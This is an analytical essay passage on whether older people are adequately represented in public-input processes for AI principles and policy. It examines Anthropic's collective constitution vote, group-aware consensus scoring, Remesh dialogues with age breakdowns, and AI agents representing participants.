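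Huang and colleagues chose not to use demographic information in their analysis because they were concerned about privacy and did not want to claim that a few participants spoke for everyone in their group. They acknowledged that breaking down the results by demographic group could be "highly beneficial", for example to check whether marginalised people were adequately represented.

The number of participants is also not entirely clear. The paper gives a sample of 1,002, but its diagram of the two opinion groups shows 708 people in one and 386 in the other, or 1,094 in total. According to the blog post, its version of the diagram uses raw data from before the researchers removed invalid participants, which probably explains the difference. The reported average of 34 votes per person also fits the larger total better, since 38,252 votes divided among 1,002 people would average about 38 each.

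Even if each vote were linked to the voter's age, the votes would give only a rough estimate of older people's support for any one statement. If all 38,252 votes had gone to the 275 statements that survived moderation, each statement would have received about 139 on average. People aged 65 and over made up between 22% and 24% of US adults at the time, so a proportionate sample would have supplied about 32 of those votes. The margin of error for their support would be about 17 percentage points. An average across many statements would be more precise, and could show whether older people disagreed with the final principles more often than younger people did.

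The high level of agreement in the vote does limit how much disagreement by age there could have been. Huang and colleagues measured how divided people were on each statement with a polarisation index:

polarisation = 1 − |share who agreed − share who disagreed|

The index is 0 when everyone takes the same side and 1 when they split evenly. The median was 0.25, which means that 87.5% took one side and 12.5% took the other, excluding people who passed. If 24% of the voters on such a statement were 65 or over, at most about half of those older voters could have been on the losing side, whereas all of them could have been if they made up only 12% of the voters.

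### What group-aware consensus protects

To choose principles from the 275 statements, Huang and colleagues first needed to find the opinion groups. Polis identified these groups from participants' votes, without using their ages. It placed each participant on a two-dimensional map using principal component analysis, which finds the main ways in which people's votes differ. It then used k-means clustering to group participants who were close together on the map.

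For each statement, the researchers estimated the chance that a random member of each opinion group would agree, and multiplied these estimates together. With two groups, the formula is:

group-aware consensus = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2)

Multiplying the groups' agreement rates prevents a large group from outvoting a small one. If everyone in the larger group agrees with a statement but only half the smaller group does, the score is 0.5, whatever the groups' sizes. The scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96 and averaged 0.64.

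The researchers set a limit of 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off score at 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each to pass, since 0.85 × 0.85 is about 0.723. Two opposing statements failed, one that an AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights and one that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The opinion groups disagreed about both, and the score was designed to exclude such statements.

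It does not protect age groups in this way. In an invented example, 95% of younger people and 30% of older people agree that a chatbot should be as brief as possible. If older people make up 12% of both opinion groups, agreement in each group is 0.88 × 95% + 0.12 × 30%, or 87.2%, and the statement passes easily. If they make up 40% of both, agreement falls to 69% and the statement fails.

| Where older people are | Agreement in group 1 | Agreement in group 2 | Score | Result at 0.723 |
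|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% of each group | 87.2% | 87.2% | 0.76 | Enters |
| 40% of each group | 69.0% | 69.0% | 0.48 | Fails |
| 12% overall, all in the smaller group | 95.0% | 72.9% | 0.69 | Fails |
| A separate opinion group | 95.0% | 30.0% | 0.29 | Fails |

In the first two rows, the result changes when older people exceed about 15% of each group. The third row uses the relative sizes of the project's real opinion groups. It has no more older people than the first row, but they are concentrated in the smaller group, so their objections are enough to keep the statement out. Older people would have the strongest protection if they formed their own opinion group, but they would have to vote differently from everyone else on many statements to do so.

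The example treats the cut-off as fixed, but it depended on how the other statements scored. If having more older voters had lowered every score by a similar amount, the cut-off would have fallen too, and the same statements would have made the list. A different mix of ages changes the list only if it lowers some statements' scores more than others.

If the organisers had each voter's age, they could easily calculate agreement among younger and older people separately and set a minimum for each group. In the example, older people's support would be 30% whether they were 12% or 40% of the sample. Including more of them would only make that estimate more precise.

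The researchers also influenced the list before any scoring, because they removed statements about a product's features rather than its values. They might have rejected a request from someone with poor eyesight for larger type, or for a telephone number answered by a person. This rule was reasonable for a project that could change only how a model was trained. But if older people's main difficulties are with using chatbots at all, a constitution is the wrong place to look for their preferences.

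### How much did the principles change the model?

The final public constitution had 75 principles, and about half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. It put more emphasis than Anthropic's on objectivity, clear and concise answers, and accessibility for people with disabilities. One principle was about accepting people of different ages, races, religions and economic backgrounds. Older people might particularly welcome some of these principles, but without participants' ages, nobody can tell which age groups proposed or supported them.

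Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. They gave both a test called BBQ, which asks questions that cannot be answered from the information given. A question might describe a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old in a phone shop and ask which one needed help. A model that picks the older person is relying on a stereotype. Axios reported in *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) that the public model was less biased in all nine categories, including age.

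This is evidence that the public constitution reduced stereotyping, including stereotyping about age. It does not show that older people had more influence on the model or would be happier using it, since a group of only twenty-year-olds could also have written a principle against prejudice.

People who compared the models rated them about equally. The raters came from Surge AI and made 500 comparisons for each pair of models, but the paper does not report their ages. The largest gap between the public model and the one trained on Anthropic's principles was 22 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, which means that raters would prefer the higher-rated model about 53% of the time.

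If replacing the whole constitution had such a small effect on these ratings, changing two or three principles by recruiting more older people would probably have had a smaller one. Each judgement in training used one principle, so if the principles came up equally often, each of the 75 would have guided about 1.3% of the judgements. The researchers also trained both models on the same requests, and later thought this was probably a mistake because some public principles may not have been relevant to any of those requests.

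However, the ratings covered only general helpfulness and harmlessness, and the models' answers differed on particular subjects. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it was real, while the other replied that it had no view. A principle that mattered mainly to older people could similarly change a model's answers on a few subjects but hardly change its overall rating.

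Both models also learned helpfulness from the same human feedback data. The public vote changed the written principles but not these earlier preference labels, so any age skew among the people who supplied the labels would have affected both models. A developer who recruits members of the public by age to help draft a constitution would still have to consider the ages of its paid raters.

### Dialogues that counted age groups separately

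Another project from 2023 recorded participants' ages with their votes. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, used the Remesh platform to develop guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each topic took about two weeks, cost around $10,000 and involved more than 1,500 people.

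The process began with 200 to 300 people from Prolific, whom the researchers selected to match the US census. They learned about the subject, answered open questions, and voted on each other's answers. GPT-4 then turned the most widely supported answers into draft rules. Experts revised the draft, a second group of the public commented on it, and a third group voted on the final version.

Instead of excluding people who know little about the subject, organisers can educate participants first. This also gives the organisers some influence over what participants think, because the organisers choose the information.

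Konya and colleagues show some results from a vaccine dialogue with 273 participants. Of these, 84 (30.8%) were 55 or over, compared with 38% of US adults. The ratio of 0.8 is much higher than in most of the early chatbot projects, but still low for a sample balanced to the census. Prolific's other customers have also found that places for older people are harder to fill.

The published results also break down agreement by age. All the answers below had 55% support overall (the platform's age labels overlap slightly).

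| What the AI should do when experts disagree about a vaccine | Under 34 | 33–54 | 55+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give all available information and refer people to the CDC, the US public health agency | 46% | 56% | 63% |
| Give only information from the AMA, the US doctors' association | 46% | 56% | 62% |
| Explain that there is a debate and set out the arguments | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Leave the subject to professionals | 55% | 52% | 57% |

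Older participants were 16 to 17 percentage points more likely than the youngest to support relying on official medical bodies. The youngest group had 82 people and the oldest had 84, so the margin of error on a difference would be about 15 points even if everyone had voted on every answer. But each person voted on only a small fraction of the answers, and software estimated the remaining votes. These gaps are also the widest among 11 answers, and some large gaps would appear by chance.

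Part of the difference may come from the oldest group's greater willingness to agree with any answer. That group agreed more than the youngest with nine of the 11 answers, and its average agreement was 58.5%, compared with 51.7%. Subtracting that general difference of about 7 points would leave a gap of about 10 points on the official bodies. This evidence is a useful sign of where to look for age differences, but it is too weak to establish one.

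Konya and colleagues used figures like these to choose which answers to develop. They ranked each answer by its support in the demographic group that liked it least, a score called max-min bridging agreement. Referring people to the CDC would score 46%, its support among the youngest participants. Explaining the debate would score 51%, its support among people who were not religious, which was its lowest in any of the age, sex and religion groups shown. Explaining the debate would therefore rank higher, although both answers had the same support overall.

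The same method would have flagged the statement about brevity in the earlier example, because only 30% of older people supported it. But a score based on the least supportive group is sensitive to chance, particularly when a group is small. If a project divides 250 people into many groups, at least one may show low support for almost any proposal. Broad age bands reduce this problem, but they put people of 55 and 85 in the same group.

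Support for the three finished sets of guidelines ranged from 75% to 81% among all participants and was at least 70% in every demographic group the researchers examined, including age groups. This is better evidence of agreement between generations than a high group-aware consensus score, because it measures support by age. However, people can support a set of guidelines as a whole while disliking some of its rules. The project also did not train a model on the guidelines.

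### Consultations across countries, and a much larger survey

Projects that recruit worldwide need a different reference population. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world for their views on chatbot replies and compared these with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The Collective Intelligence Project consults people in many countries about AI through a series called Global Dialogues.

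Adults worldwide are younger on average than adults in the United States, so an international sample could look young by American standards and still match the world's adult population. If most of its older participants live in Europe and most of its younger ones in South Asia, an apparent difference between generations may be a difference between regions. Separating the two would require comparing older and younger people within the same country, but a sample of 1,000 spread over many countries may have only a few older people in each.

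Large surveys can measure age differences more precisely, though they ask people for opinions rather than having them write principles. In November and December 2025, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans through the polling company YouGov for its Anthropic Public Record. Unlike the 2023 vote, the survey deliberately included people who do not use AI. If 24% of respondents were 65 or over, the margin of error for that group of about 12,500 people would be around one percentage point before allowing for weighting.

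A developer could combine the two methods by having a small group draft principles and then surveying a large number of people of all ages about them. The survey could show that older people reject a principle, but respondents could add principles the group had not thought of only if the survey invited suggestions.

### Could AI agents speak for missing age groups?

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) propose having AI agents take part in discussions on people's behalf. An agent interviews a person about a subject, then argues for that person's views in a group of five agents. Another AI model writes the resulting policy. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, suggest that this could let people contribute to far more decisions than they would otherwise have time for.

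The researchers developed the system using 368 fictional people. A language model wrote their life stories, based on the US distribution of age, gender, occupation and other traits. In one experiment, groups of agents representing these characters wrote policies for large teams of AI agents. The characters, again simulated by a language model, found the rule they most wanted in 90% of the policies written by their own group and in 69% of those written by a group in which they had no agent.

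Being represented therefore helped, although most of the absent characters still found the rule they wanted. The agents also agreed very easily, though real people would probably have been harder to satisfy. Every discussion ended at the earliest point the system allowed, so Anthis and colleagues switched to a task in which the agents had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities.

They then tested the system with 746 people from Prolific, using US quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and politics. Each person tried three methods and rated them from 1 to 10. On average, they gave 7.6 to joining a discussion with four AI agents, 6.9 to having an agent take part for them, and 6.1 to giving their views to a single AI model that wrote a policy alone. Having an agent therefore closed about half the gap between the single model and taking part in person. On a longer satisfaction questionnaire,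 it closed 68% of the gap.

The age quotas make this a better test than recruiting whoever was available, but the study does not report separate results for older participants. Gender and ethnicity made little difference to which method people preferred. People who already used AI more were more satisfied with all three methods. Older people use AI less on average, so this could be a disadvantage for a system meant to include them. Anthis and colleagues say future studies should include, among others, people who do not use survey sites.

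An agent could have advantages for an older person who is willing to take part. One short interview is easier to fit around poor health or caring for a relative than a series of meetings. Some participants who joined the discussion themselves said they had struggled to keep up with the AI agents.

People may get different amounts of influence depending on how they instruct their agents. Anthis and colleagues measured influence by how closely the final budget matched the one a character wanted, on a scale from 0 to 100. In a version of the experiment that used only Google's Gemini models, each extra ten words per message raised the match by 0.36 points. An agent whose messages were 50 words longer would therefore gain about 1.8 points, nearly a third of the 6.2-point benefit of having an agent in the group at all.

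Agents with instructions to be less cooperative also gained influence. If older people tended to ask their agents for short, polite contributions, their views would have less influence even if the right number of them took part. The study does not test whether older people would do this. Organisers could reduce the problem by giving every agent the same word limit and style.

Invented characters are much less useful for filling gaps. A language model can write the life story of a 78-year-old widower in Ohio and produce opinions to match, but those opinions come from the model's training, not from new contact with people of that age. Occhipinti and colleagues found that telling a model to answer as someone of a given age is unreliable. Anthis and colleagues used life stories partly to avoid the stereotyped answers that such simple instructions can produce. They do not claim that their characters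 accurately predict human behaviour, and they recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it.

Amplifying people's input does not increase the number of people consulted. If agents for 20 older people each joined 100 discussions, older people would appear to have taken part 2,000 times, but the discussions would still include the views of only 20 older people. An organiser who wants to know what older people think would have to recruit more of them for the interviews, including some who had never used a chatbot and might prefer to talk by telephone.
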